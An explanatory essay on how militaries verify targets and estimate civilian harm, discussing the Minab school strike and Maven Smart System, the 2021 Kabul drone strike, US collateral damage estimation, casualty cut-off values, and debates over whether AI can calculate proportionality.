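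Adm. Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress that the school was on an active IRGC missile base, according to the Turkish daily Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*. Even if that were true, the school itself would have had to qualify as a military objective. Human Rights Watch says nobody has presented evidence of a military objective in or near the school grounds at the time.

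### What is known about the role of AI

People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the record of the Minab site, which still classified it as an IRGC facility, went into Maven Smart System with other potential targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. They said Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Some Central Command staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why.

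Palantir, which makes Maven Smart System, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's sources also blamed people throughout the targeting chain rather than an algorithm. These accounts are compatible with Bloomberg's, because software can process a false record as designed while its users wrongly assume it has checked the record.

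CNN's account is harder to fit with the idea that staff were waiting for a machine to warn them, because it says they did receive warnings from the databases. Perhaps the warnings were in the databases but did not appear in Maven, so some people saw them and others did not. This is a guess, but knowing where the warnings appeared would show whether the main failure was in the software's design or in the commanders' decisions.

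The public also does not know whether an AI model ranked or recommended the school, or whether a person did so using Maven as a database and display. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on March 12 whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a human had verified it. After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for how many they catch or miss.

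The Pentagon has not released its final report, which might answer these questions. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April and that the command then wanted to examine further what had happened. CNN's other sources said that leaders had never ordered the last stage of the usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts typically review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. The official responded that the internal investigation was intended to replace it.

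In October, advisers to Hegseth were planning to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The report was still unpublished nine months into the war, according to an Atlantic article that the Lebanese news site Lebanon 24 summarized in *تقرير أميركي*. Most of what the public knows about the causes of the strike therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame the software, the commanders or the staffing cuts.

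### Eight hours of live video in Kabul

US forces made a different kind of mistake in Kabul on August 29, 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from the Islamic State's Afghan branch, ISIS-K, had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in the city. Drone crews and analysts found one near a suspected ISIS-K location and followed it for about eight hours.

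The strike team watched the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, pick up and drop off other men and load containers into the car, and took this for signs of a bomb plot. Ahmadi worked for an American aid group, and the containers apparently held water. When he pulled into the courtyard of his home, a drone fired a missile that killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

Lt. Gen. Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and presented his findings on November 3, 2021. He called it an honest mistake and found no violation of the law of war. He attributed it to confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes), errors in carrying out the strike, and communication breakdowns. The video showed a child at the compound about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time. He recommended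 better information sharing, a review of how crews check for civilians, and measures against confirmation bias, including assigning someone in the strike cell to challenge the prevailing interpretation.

The Kabul strike shows that current surveillance may not be enough to verify a target. The team had hours of recent footage, but more footage helps only if it helps distinguish between the competing explanations. If an aid worker is about as likely as a bomber to load containers into a car, seeing a man do it barely changes the odds that he is a bomber, however clear the footage. To test their theory that he was a bomber, the team needed to ask what an aid worker's ordinary day would look like from above. They could then have looked for behavior that fitted one explanation better than the other.

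At Minab, by contrast, the database contained a false description before anyone planned the strike, and a recent image might have corrected it. In both the Minab and Kabul strikes, the missiles hit the objects US forces meant to hit. Even a perfect detector would have found only a building at Minab and a white sedan, a man and some containers in Kabul.

Other software could have helped at certain points. A program that compares satellite images over time might have flagged the new wall at Minab, although an analyst noticed the changes and the warning had no effect. In Kabul, a person detector might have detected the child. That could have delayed or stopped the strike, but it would not have shown the team that Ahmadi was an aid worker. If they had still believed he was about to bomb the airport, they might have attacked him later, somewhere else.

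### What reaches the commander

A commander rarely has time to study the raw evidence, so what he knows about a target depends on what analysts collected and how they interpreted and described it. Each type of source leaves something out. An image does not show the inside of a building, and a drone's camera misses whatever is outside its field of view. An intercepted call reveals at best what the speaker believes, which may be false. Voss recommends asking how accurate each piece of intelligence is, what else could explain it and what other intelligence could disprove it.

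Analysts also have to decide where to look. A military never has enough sensors for every request, so US commanders set priorities, mostly concerning the enemy's weapons, plans and headquarters. Voss notes that these priorities rarely include civilian objects, so forces collect less information about them. A target folder may therefore contain ten pages on a naval base and nothing on the building next door. Analysts also tend not to lower their confidence when relevant information is missing, which Voss calls an "out of sight, out of mind" response. They may treat a folder that doesn't mention a school as evidence that there is no school, even though nobody has checked.

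Analysts can lose more information when they summarize. Voss explains that people find uncertain evidence hard to handle and tend to either accept or reject it completely. In the US intelligence community's standards, "likely" can mean a 55% chance and "unlikely" a 45% chance, so two words that sound like opposites may differ by only ten percentage points. Analysts are supposed to report these probabilities separately from their confidence in their own judgment, but they sometimes mix the two.

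The same standards require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate facts from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. In 2022 Congress ordered yearly training in them for five years. Voss presumes this was because analysts were not applying them well enough. A commander who knows the standards can at least send back a report that doesn't meet them.

A commander may have little chance of catching an error in the information others give him. In March 2019 a US airstrike at Baghuz, in Syria, killed between four and 64 civilians, depending on the source. Allied Syrian fighters had given assurances that there were no civilians in the area, American troops on the ground reported seeing none, and analysts could not make out any in the drone video. An Army general who later reviewed the strike concluded that the ground commander had, "through no fault of his own," relied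 on data that was "not fully accurate."

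## How is expected civilian harm estimated?

Once staff have verified a target, they still have to estimate how much harm an attack on it would do to civilians and civilian objects. This is called a collateral damage estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction released under US freedom of information law, describes the American method in detail. According to Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, US commands have since moved to a later, classified edition, so some of the details may have changed.

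### Five questions and five levels

Under the 2015 instruction, a force must answer five questions before it attacks any target:

1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties would the attack probably cause?
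5. Would that harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to approve the attack?

The analysts who estimate harm mostly work on the middle three questions. They confirm that someone else has identified the target, and stop if no one has. According to a footnote to the first question, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target, an error the analysts assume no one has made.

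The analysis has up to five levels.

| Level | What analysts do |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Apply a single radius that covers almost any conventional US weapon |
| 2. General analysis | Apply a radius for guided weapons |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | Apply the radius for the particular weapon staff have chosen |
| 4. Refined analysis | Allow for how nearby buildings are constructed, assuming that civilians are indoors |
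| 5. Casualty analysis | Estimate the number of civilian casualties |

The radius in the first four rows is the collateral effects radius, the distance from the explosion beyond which the risk to civilians falls below a set threshold. It allows for errors in the target's coordinates and the weapon's aim. Analysts draw it around the target and look for civilian objects inside. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and they can stop; otherwise it is "high" and they go on to the next level. A depot with a house down the road might be "high" at Level 1 but "low" at Level 3, because the effects of the chosen weapon would not reach the house. Each further level also restricts how the force may attack, which can make the attack more likely to fail or put the aircrew in more danger.

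People can still get hurt when the estimate is "low". At the first three levels, the threshold is a 10% chance of a serious wound to a person standing in the open. If 20 children were playing just outside the circle, each with a risk just under 10%, the force should expect nearly two serious injuries. The specialists who compile the radii round them up, so the real risk at the edge is probably smaller.

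### Counting people by floor space

At Level 5, analysts stop measuring distances and start counting people. They rarely know who is in a building, so they work from its size and function:

casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people per 1,000 square feet comes from a table that each regional command maintains. The table gives different figures for houses, schools, hospitals, shops and other types of building, and for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25, depending mainly on how close the people are to the explosion and whether they are indoors.

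Suppose an attack would affect a shop and part of an apartment building. The densities here are invented.

| | Shop | Apartments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected floor area (sq ft) | 2,000 | 6,000 | |
| People per 1,000 sq ft by day | 4 | 1 | |
| People per 1,000 sq ft at night | 0 | 3 | |
| Casualty factor | 1 | 0.25 | |
| Day estimate | 8 | 1.5 | 9.5, rounded up to 10 |
| Night estimate | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5, rounded up to 5 |

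Analysts then compare the totals with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs higher-level approval. If the cut-off is 5, they can call the estimate "low" only if the force attacks at night. A night attack protects the shoppers but triples the expected casualties among the residents.

The result depends heavily on the density figures. If relatives from a bombed district have moved into the apartments and there are 10 people per 1,000 square feet at night, the estimate rises from 5 to 15. Analysts may replace the table's figure with a better one if someone has watched the building and recorded its daily pattern of life. Otherwise they use the norm for that type of building. For tents with no observed pattern, they use the figure for poor rural housing, which could be far too low in a crowded camp.

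The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that commanders should never treat the estimate as a precise "casualty count." It is also unclear whether the estimate includes the injured or only the dead. "Casualties" in military usage normally include the injured, but Defense Daily describes the cut-off as a limit on how many people a strike is likely to kill.

### What the method leaves out

The instruction's exclusions include people whose presence analysts can't predict, such as pedestrians and passengers in passing cars. Analysts do count crowds they can expect from available intelligence, such as those at a soccer match or in rush-hour traffic. On an ordinary street, the number of people left out may be small but is rarely zero. If 40 people an hour walk past a target and each spends a minute and a half within range, an average of one person is within range at any moment (40 × 1.5 ÷ 60).

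The method also assumes that weapons work as designed and hit where their users aim them. It does not cover secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition or fuel stored at the target, because nobody can consistently predict them. It also leaves out debris thrown by the blast. The Joint Chiefs describe this debris as a significant hazard in practice, but nobody had worked out how to model its effects.

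Some attacks need no formal estimate. The 2015 instruction exempts most guns and rockets fired directly from helicopters and planes, so it would probably not have required an estimate for the helicopter fire at Barisha. When time is short, an aircrew or a forward observer can make a simplified "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded mode that can increase the risk.

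An American strike in Mosul on March 17, 2017, shows how two of these problems can combine. The target was two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building. The bomb killed them and, according to the Pentagon's investigation, set off explosives the group had planted there. More than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had kept drones from filming the building for the previous two days, and the commander who approved the strike did not know that so many people were inside. The investigating officer, Brig. Gen. Matthew Isler, concluded that the commander would have refused if he had known. Better information about who was in the building might therefore have prevented the strike, even if nobody had suspected the explosives.

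An attack can also harm people far outside the radius by cutting off water, electricity or medical care. The US method covers some of this. Analysts check whether a strike could cause toxic plumes, floods or uncontrollable fires, and specialist agencies estimate those casualties separately. Power lines that supply civilians also count as no-strike objects. But the casualty worksheet doesn't include patients harmed when a hospital loses power, such as those on dialysis.

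Suppose a force destroys an unstaffed pumping station at night, when nobody is within range. The worksheet shows zero expected civilian casualties. If the station supplies 50,000 people, of whom one normally dies each day, and dirty water doubles that rate for a month, about 30 more people will die. Estimating these deaths requires information about wells, repair crews and the population's health, which targeting staff may not have. The estimate is also much less certain than a count of people in a building, because it depends on how quickly somebody restores the water supply. But leaving it out amounts to assuming that the loss of water will kill nobody.

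### When the building may be the wrong one

The casualty estimate answers a conditional question: if this is the right target, how many bystanders will the attack harm? A commander who is unsure of the target also needs to know what would happen if it is the wrong one. The two answers can be combined:

expected toll = (chance the target is right × deaths if right) + (chance it is wrong × deaths if wrong)

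Suppose staff expect a strike to kill 3 bystanders if the building is the right one, but there is a 20% chance that it is the wrong one and the strike would kill all 30 civilians inside. The expected toll is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 30 = 2.4 + 6 = 8.4 deaths, nearly three times the 3 that the commander would see on the worksheet.

In 100 such strikes, 80 would kill 3 bystanders each and 20 would kill 30 civilians each. The total would be 840 deaths, an average of 8.4 per strike, compared with the 300 deaths estimated on the worksheets.

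The breakdown also shows which precaution would reduce the expected toll most. If staff chose a smaller weapon that killed 1 bystander instead of 3 but still killed everyone in the building, the expected toll would fall from 8.4 to 6.8. If they kept the original weapon but watched the building long enough to cut the chance of a mistake to 5%, it would fall to 4.35 (0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 30). Staff who looked only at the worksheet would pick the smaller weapon, because more surveillance would not change the worksheet's estimate of 3 deaths.

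Even when the expected toll is low, a commander must first be sure enough that the building is a military objective. Both numbers also have to be realistic. The 30 civilians in the example are easy to include because somebody knew about them, but in practice staff who have mistaken a building for something else probably don't know who is in it.

This is especially dangerous because the worksheet counts the people inside a target only if the target is dual-use or intelligence shows the enemy is using civilians there as human shields. Analysts who mistook the school at Minab for a naval building would have had no reason to use the density figure for schools. They could have filled in every line for the surrounding buildings correctly without counting the children inside the school.

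### Cut-off values and who approves

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran a Predator drone cell in 2001, traces the cut-off to a missed chance to strike the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. On October 7, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, a drone crew found Omar getting into a car with four people around him. Gersten says his team knew they were bodyguards, but a lawyer at Central Command's headquarters objected that nobody could prove it. Omar drove away, and US forces never caught him.

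Gersten told Defense Daily that Central Command held a conference some months later to agree on limits in advance. Under a limit of 6, a commander who saw four possible civilians could go ahead without asking anyone. He would not have to settle whether they were bodyguards, as long as he treated them as civilians and judged whether their deaths would be excessive.

The numbers have varied with the war, the target and the government:

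- For the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the limit was 30.
- Under President Obama, it was zero for most targets until commanders received looser rules at the end of 2016. Gersten says a target such as Osama bin Laden would have had a value of 30.
- In 2018 the Pentagon dropped cut-off values from its doctrine. A spokesman said that it had not found them "to be either effective or useful."

Under the 2015 instruction, if estimated civilian harm exceeded a cut-off at every time of day, the decision to strike went to the defense secretary or the president, unless they had delegated it. The instruction also states that nothing in the method changes a commander's rights or obligations under the law of war. CICDE (2014), the French forces' doctrine center, likewise presents its estimation method as a tool to support decisions "rather than a restrictive framework."

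A strike below the cut-off can therefore be illegal, and one above it can be lawful if the military advantage is great enough. If the value is 5, for example, a major may have the authority to approve an attack expected to kill four children and one sentry, but the children's deaths may still be excessive. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues that a value of zero goes far beyond what the law requires, lengthens wars, and gives groups such as the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

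Approval from a higher commander is not necessarily a strict check. Gersten recalled waking Gen. Lloyd Austin, then the head of Central Command, to ask for a value of 15. He said Austin told him to use his own judgment "100 times out of 100." This is one officer's memory, and he may have asked only when he had a strong case. But if his account is accurate, the cut-off mostly served to make him stop and explain himself. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch values the cut-off as a way to force a conversation about what harm is acceptable.

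Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower values lead to better outcomes for civilians. That seems plausible, but governments may also raise the values when fighting moves into crowded cities, where more civilians would die anyway.

Israel reportedly raised its limits on expected civilian harm immediately after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The military let mid-ranking officers order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk and removed a limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger in a day, according to a New York Times investigation summarized by Reuters and carried in Dawn. The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who helped choose and vet targets, according to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after October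 7 but said its forces had consistently followed the law.

The daily limit may have mattered as much as the limit per strike. Officers who ordered 50 strikes in a day, each estimated to put 20 civilians at risk, could endanger 1,000 civilians without exceeding the limit for any single strike. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* notes that the Times used Airwars' records of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. Those records show how deadly individual strikes were, but checking the accuracy of the Israeli estimates would also require the number of deaths officers had expected from each strike.

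### Do the estimates match what happens?

Larry Lewis, who wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, says predicted and actual harm differ and that the Pentagon needs statistics on the difference to calibrate its tools. A Pentagon spokesman replied that isolating the effect of one tool is generally not practical because so many factors affect civilian casualties. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later investigated airstrikes for the UN, told Defense Daily that in more than 20 years he had not seen the Pentagon reconcile its estimates with the results.

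The spokesman has a point about tools, since a drop in deaths could come from better software, easier targets or a quieter month. Testing the accuracy of the estimates is simpler. If staff expected one death in each of 100 strikes and investigators found 250 deaths, the estimates were too low by a factor of 2.5, whatever the cause. Investigators would have to choose the strikes at random. Checking only strikes with reported deaths would make the estimates look worse than they are, and skipping dangerous areas might leave out the deadliest strikes.

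Armed forces could also benefit from such a test. According to another Defense Daily article, correcting overestimates would give commanders more freedom to act, and correcting underestimates would protect civilians.

Official counts of civilian casualties can change years after a strike. The military had acknowledged killing a woman and a child in a 2018 airstrike near El Burr, Somalia. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) adds a teenage boy to that count. Civil society groups had supplied new information, and investigators had re-examined the footage with new methods and interviewed more people. The report also adds eight deaths and 14 injuries from a 2018 ground operation supported by aircraft in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, where investigators could draw on site visits and witness interviews.

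For 2025, the department counts 153 civilians killed and 243 injured, all in three airstrikes in Yemen.

| Strike in Yemen, April 2025 | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Sanaa, April 6 | 5 | 25 |
| Ras Isa port, April 17 | 80 | 171 |
| Saada, April 28 | 68 | 47 |

The units involved relied on intelligence, imagery and open sources, and did not visit the sites or interview witnesses because the areas were contested. The report's text swaps the numbers of dead and injured at Saada, and only the figures in its table fit the totals. Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen in February 2026, so the count may rise. The report does not list the harm staff expected before each strike, so readers can't tell whether the 80 deaths at Ras Isa were a surprise or matched an approved estimate.

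### What AI could add

The density tables are an obvious first thing to improve. Garlasco says his team used old census figures in 2003, which biased its models. He later worked with a US university on tools for the Pentagon that would combine data from many cell phones to show when people were in an area. A program could update such an estimate hourly, while a census may be decades old.

The New York Times investigation reported that Israeli forces often relied on a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk to civilians, as quoted in Nukta's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. The model depended mainly on phone use across a wider neighborhood. In earlier campaigns, Israeli forces had commonly put the particular building under extensive surveillance, according to the Times text reposted in Palestina Komitee's *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters,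 killing many more civilians*. The investigation also reported that the military sometimes struck several hours after it had last located the target.

An estimate of how many people are in each building can be correct on average for a neighborhood but wrong for every building in it. For example, suppose 40 buildings normally house 800 people. Phone data correctly show that 600 have fled, so the model assigns 5 of the remaining 200 people to each building. But families often shelter together. If the 200 are split evenly among four buildings, each of those holds 50 people and the other 36 are empty. With a cut-off of 20, every building would pass, including the four where a strike could kill 50. Phone data can also miss small children and people with no electricity to charge a phone.

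Software that detects people in drone video could help with passersby, whom the US method leaves out. It could monitor the street until launch and warn the crew if somebody walked into range. Missing a person is more dangerous here than a false alarm, so users should accept more false positives than they would when searching for targets. But a camera shows only people in the open. The civilians in Mosul were inside the building, so a lack of detections would not have been evidence that it was empty.

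Programs that compare images over time could show when an estimate is out of date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) barred analysts from using images more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed. The 2015 edition allowed older images but required analysts to tell the commander about the added risk. If a program flagged new tents, cars or a playground, staff would know which estimates to redo first.

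There is little public evidence that any of these tools has made estimates more accurate. The US military already uses software called the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, which automates and speeds up much of the process. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it saw no need for statistics on how well this tool or its predecessor works.

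## Can proportionality be calculated?

Suppose staff correctly estimate that an attack on an ammunition depot will kill six civilians. The commander still has to decide whether six deaths are too many for what the attack would achieve, and no treaty gives a number. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) takes the example of a strike on a mid-level commander, for which an attacker might accept five, ten or twenty civilian deaths, and concludes that nobody could write a general quota. Critics of the rule reply that attackers can easily exploit this vagueness.

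### What the rule compares

Additional Protocol I contains the rule twice. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack as indiscriminate if it may be expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated." Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires those who plan or decide on such an attack to refrain from launching it. The rule is also customary law, so it binds the United States and applies in wars against armed groups. Gillard (2018), in a paper for the think tank Chatham House, stresses that it covers every attack, including one made in the heat of battle, although a patrol under fire has much less information reasonably available than a headquarters.

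The harm consists of civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these. A commander therefore has to add up unlike things, such as two dead shopkeepers, a child who loses a leg and a burned school, before comparing the total with the expected military advantage.

A "concrete and direct" advantage is one that staff can identify and link fairly closely to the attack. Destroying a depot counts if it would leave the enemy's guns without shells for two days, but a hope that the enemy's population will tire of the war does not. Lawyers are less sure whether the safety of the attacker's own forces counts, which was a separate agenda item at an ICRC expert meeting on proportionality. A pilot who drops a bomb from high altitude is safer but may endanger more civilians. If the pilot's safety is part of the advantage, any extra civilian deaths become easier to justify.

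Lawyers often read "excessive" as a significant imbalance, so the rule does not forbid an attack whose civilian harm only slightly exceeds its military value. Whether harm is excessive depends on that value as well as on the amount of harm. Forty civilian deaths may not be excessive if the attack stops an offensive against a city, but one may be if the attack only destroys a parked truck.

### The reasonable commander

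Because both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, lawyers judge the decision and not its outcome. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes how they compare it with what a trained and competent commander would have decided in similar conditions, acting in good faith on the information known at the time. Two reasonable commanders may disagree about the same attack without either breaking the law. But a commander fails the test if he sincerely believes that enemy civilians' lives are worth nothing, or if he doesn't read the reports available to him.

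Suppose two commanders attack identical depots on identical intelligence. A family has just moved into a house beside one depot. Everyone reasonably thought the house was empty, and the blast kills eight people. The two decisions were equally lawful or unlawful, because investigators may consider only the information available when the commanders decided. Broude and Levy (2019) explain this rule in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out.

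The reasonable commander standard works best if trained commanders broadly agree on what civilian harm is excessive. Otherwise a reviewer who asks what such a commander would have done could get almost any answer.

### No common unit

A calculation would need something like this formula:

an attack is allowed if expected civilian harm ≤ c × military advantage

Even if staff measured the harm in deaths and the advantage in hours of delay to an enemy brigade, someone would still have to choose how many deaths an hour of delay can justify. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," the political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan says in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. He and his colleagues had hoped experts would help them find it.

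Some comparisons are possible without c. Suppose one attack would delay the brigade by 6 hours and kill two civilians, while another would delay it by 48 hours and kill five. The first attack gains 3 hours of delay per civilian death and the second gains 9.6. A commander who chose the second on that basis would still not know whether five deaths were excessive. The hours may also differ in military value. The first six might let a surrounded division escape, after which another 42 might make no difference.

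If one attack would kill fewer civilians than another and gain a greater military advantage, it is better regardless of how civilian deaths are weighed against military advantage. But the law also requires that the attack be acceptable in itself, and ranking it above the other does not establish that.

### Three bridges

The advantage also depends on what counts as part of the attack. According to *Reflections on “Incidental Harm”* (2018), lawyers agree that a commander should assess neither a single strike in isolation nor the whole military campaign. Several states declared when they ratified the protocol that they understood the advantage to mean what is expected from the attack as a whole.

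Suppose an enemy brigade can cross a river by three bridges. The attacker plans to destroy all three in one night and expects four civilian deaths at each. If software assessed the strikes one at a time, the first two would seem to achieve nothing, because the brigade could still use a remaining bridge. The third would seem to stop the brigade with four civilian deaths. Because the advantage comes from all three strikes, the harm has to be counted across all three as well, so twelve expected deaths should be weighed against stopping the brigade.

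To make that comparison, the software would need information about the current military plan. If headquarters decides at midnight that its own troops will need the bridges in the morning, the advantage of destroying them largely disappears, even though the sensor data from the river hasn't changed. A commander can also make the advantage look larger by defining the attack too broadly. If the "attack" is the entire war, the advantage is victory, and very little civilian harm would seem excessive in comparison.

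### Does doubt about the target count?

A commander who is certain enough to attack may still have some doubt about the target. Lawyers disagree about whether that doubt should count again when he weighs proportionality. In the earlier example, a building had a 20% chance of being the wrong one. Staff expected 3 bystanders to die if it was the right one and 30 civilians to die if it was not, which gives an expected toll of 8.4. The commander would weigh 8.4 deaths if the doubt counts again and 3 if it does not.

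Those who would weigh 3 point out that the rule concerns incidental harm, which is a side effect of attacking a military objective. The rules on distinction and verification already deal with mistakes in which people die because the attacker chose the wrong building. Counting those deaths in the proportionality assessment could also weaken distinction, because a large enough military advantage might seem to outweigh a 40% chance that a house is civilian.

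Those who would weigh 8.4 rely on the treaty's reference to harm that "may be expected." A commander who knows there is a one-in-five chance of killing 30 people can foresee that harm, whatever the reason for it. If he ignores that chance once he is sure enough to attack, he treats 80% certainty as 100%. But if the 20% counts as added harm, the expected military advantage also falls to 80% of its full value, because a strike on the wrong building brings none.

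The second view seems better for civilians, provided that the commander applies the two tests in order. He must first be sure enough that the target is lawful, however large the military advantage, and only then weigh the remaining risk. Counting the doubt in the second test can then stop an attack that passed the first, but it cannot justify one that failed.

Doubt about whether people near the target are civilians raises a different problem. Suppose four men are standing beside a lawful target, and software gives each a 50% chance of being a fighter. A program that added up the probabilities would count two civilians. If the commander must presume that people of doubtful status are civilians, he should count four. An engineer who programs either method, or chooses which figure the screen shows, has taken a side in a legal argument, and the commander may not know it.

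### What 1,483 people answered

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), published in the *European Journal of International Law*, tested how consistently people apply the proportionality rule. Its participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the American public. An earlier Hebrew report by three of the researchers, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), describes the experiment in more detail.

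Each participant read about two wartime attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base. The descriptions stated that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage, so that participants would judge only proportionality. Those who accepted the target as legitimate had four options: allow the attack only if it endangered no civilians, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians would die, name a maximum number of civilian deaths, or say that they could not give a reasoned answer.

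Most of the academics and officers named a number, while the public split fairly evenly between accepting no deaths, naming a number, and accepting almost any number of deaths. The table gives the numbers people named.

| Maximum civilian deaths | Academics | Officers | American public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters: median | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Headquarters: middle half of answers | 50 to 500 | 30 to 200 | 10 to 100 |
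| Air base: median | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Air base: middle half of answers | 15 to 100 | 20 to 100 | 12 to 100 |

If an attack on the headquarters would kill 100 civilians, at least half of the officers who named a number would forbid it, and at least a quarter would allow it. Among the academics, a quarter set the limit at 50 or lower and another quarter at 500 or higher. A few officers named numbers so large that the officers' average for the headquarters was 11,448, although their median was 50.

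Neither combat experience among officers nor field of study among academics explained much of the disagreement. Nationality mattered more. American academics and officers named higher numbers than the others and agreed less among themselves. Statman and colleagues divided the width of the middle half of answers by the median and proposed that agreement was reasonable only if the result was 1 or less. The closest result was 1.15, for non-American academics on the headquarters. The result for American officers on the same target was 5.43.

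The experts seem to understand what should raise or lower the limit, even though they disagree about where it is. On average, academics and officers allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the rule implies they should, while the public's answers did not reliably differ between the two. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experiment in which 331 lawyers and legal academics considered targeted killings, also found that judgments of proportionality changed with relevant facts.

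The experiment probably overstates how much commanders would differ in practice. Participants had no target file, legal adviser or staff, and they had to guess how much losing the headquarters would hurt the enemy. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor whose response appears in the Hebrew report, thinks that different estimates of the military advantage, the rule's vagueness and conflicting moral intuitions explain part of the disagreement. Real commanders also usually decide whether to approve a particular attack, which may be easier than coming up with a maximum themselves.

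Still, a tenfold range among specialists is too wide to ignore. A critic who objects that software would replace consistent human judgment has to show that such judgment exists. The disagreement is also a problem for anyone who wants to train software to make the decision. Engineers would need examples labeled "excessive" and "not excessive," and for an attack expected to kill 100 people, the label would depend on which specialist they asked. A program could apply a limit of 50 consistently even if 50 were the wrong limit.

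*In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a philosophical article about the experiment, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes viewing the rule through virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with good character. Amichai Cohen, a law professor who also responded to the Hebrew report, thinks people who search for a number misread the rule. In his view, it mainly obliges commanders to take care by gathering intelligence about civilians, planning to reduce the harm, giving warnings where possible, leaving the decision to whoever knows most about the likely effects, and investigating afterward. He says international criminal courts have never convicted anyone solely for causing excessive harm. In the few convictions involving proportionality, the attackers had also failed to take precautions.

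Reviewers can check Cohen's duties more easily than a balance of values. But a commander might carry out all five duties and still knowingly kill 500 people to destroy a truck, so the rule also needs an upper limit on harm. Statman and colleagues would keep the rule for such cases because they think experts can reliably recognize plainly excessive harm.

### The case against calculation

In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), Dorsey traces "quantification logics", habits of turning complex judgments into numbers and thresholds, from the Vietnam War to present-day AI. Dorsey argues that relying too heavily on computational models can displace the contextual judgment the law requires and make civilian harm seem normal. Dorsey also insists that forces must exhaust their precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. If a score indicates that an attack is acceptable,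 it could distract staff from asking whether a smaller bomb would do.

In her 2025 paper, Dorsey warns that a cut-off value for civilian casualties, first used to decide who approves a strike, can come to look like a measure of how many deaths are acceptable. She expects AI to strengthen this tendency because it produces more numbers, faster. She also fears that commanders who repeatedly follow its recommendations will lose the ability to assess proportionality themselves. She accepts that such tools can sometimes help prevent violations, but thinks the decision is meant to be difficult because of what is at stake.

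Dorsey is also concerned about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. If a program predicts ten deaths, a commander may stay near ten even after new information suggests thirty. The experiment by Statman and colleagues offers mixed support. Some participants first judged an attack that would kill 30 civilians, and this figure influenced the limits that academics and members of the public then set. The researchers found no such effect among officers, the group most like the commanders Dorsey has in mind, but with only 234 officers, they could have missed a modest effect.

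Dorsey goes too far when she writes that deterministic data processing leaves no room for uncertainty. A model can output a range or a probability, though that figure, like a confidence score, may be unreliable. Her point about ambiguity is stronger, because a program might correctly estimate a 70% chance of ten deaths without helping anyone decide whether that risk is worth taking.

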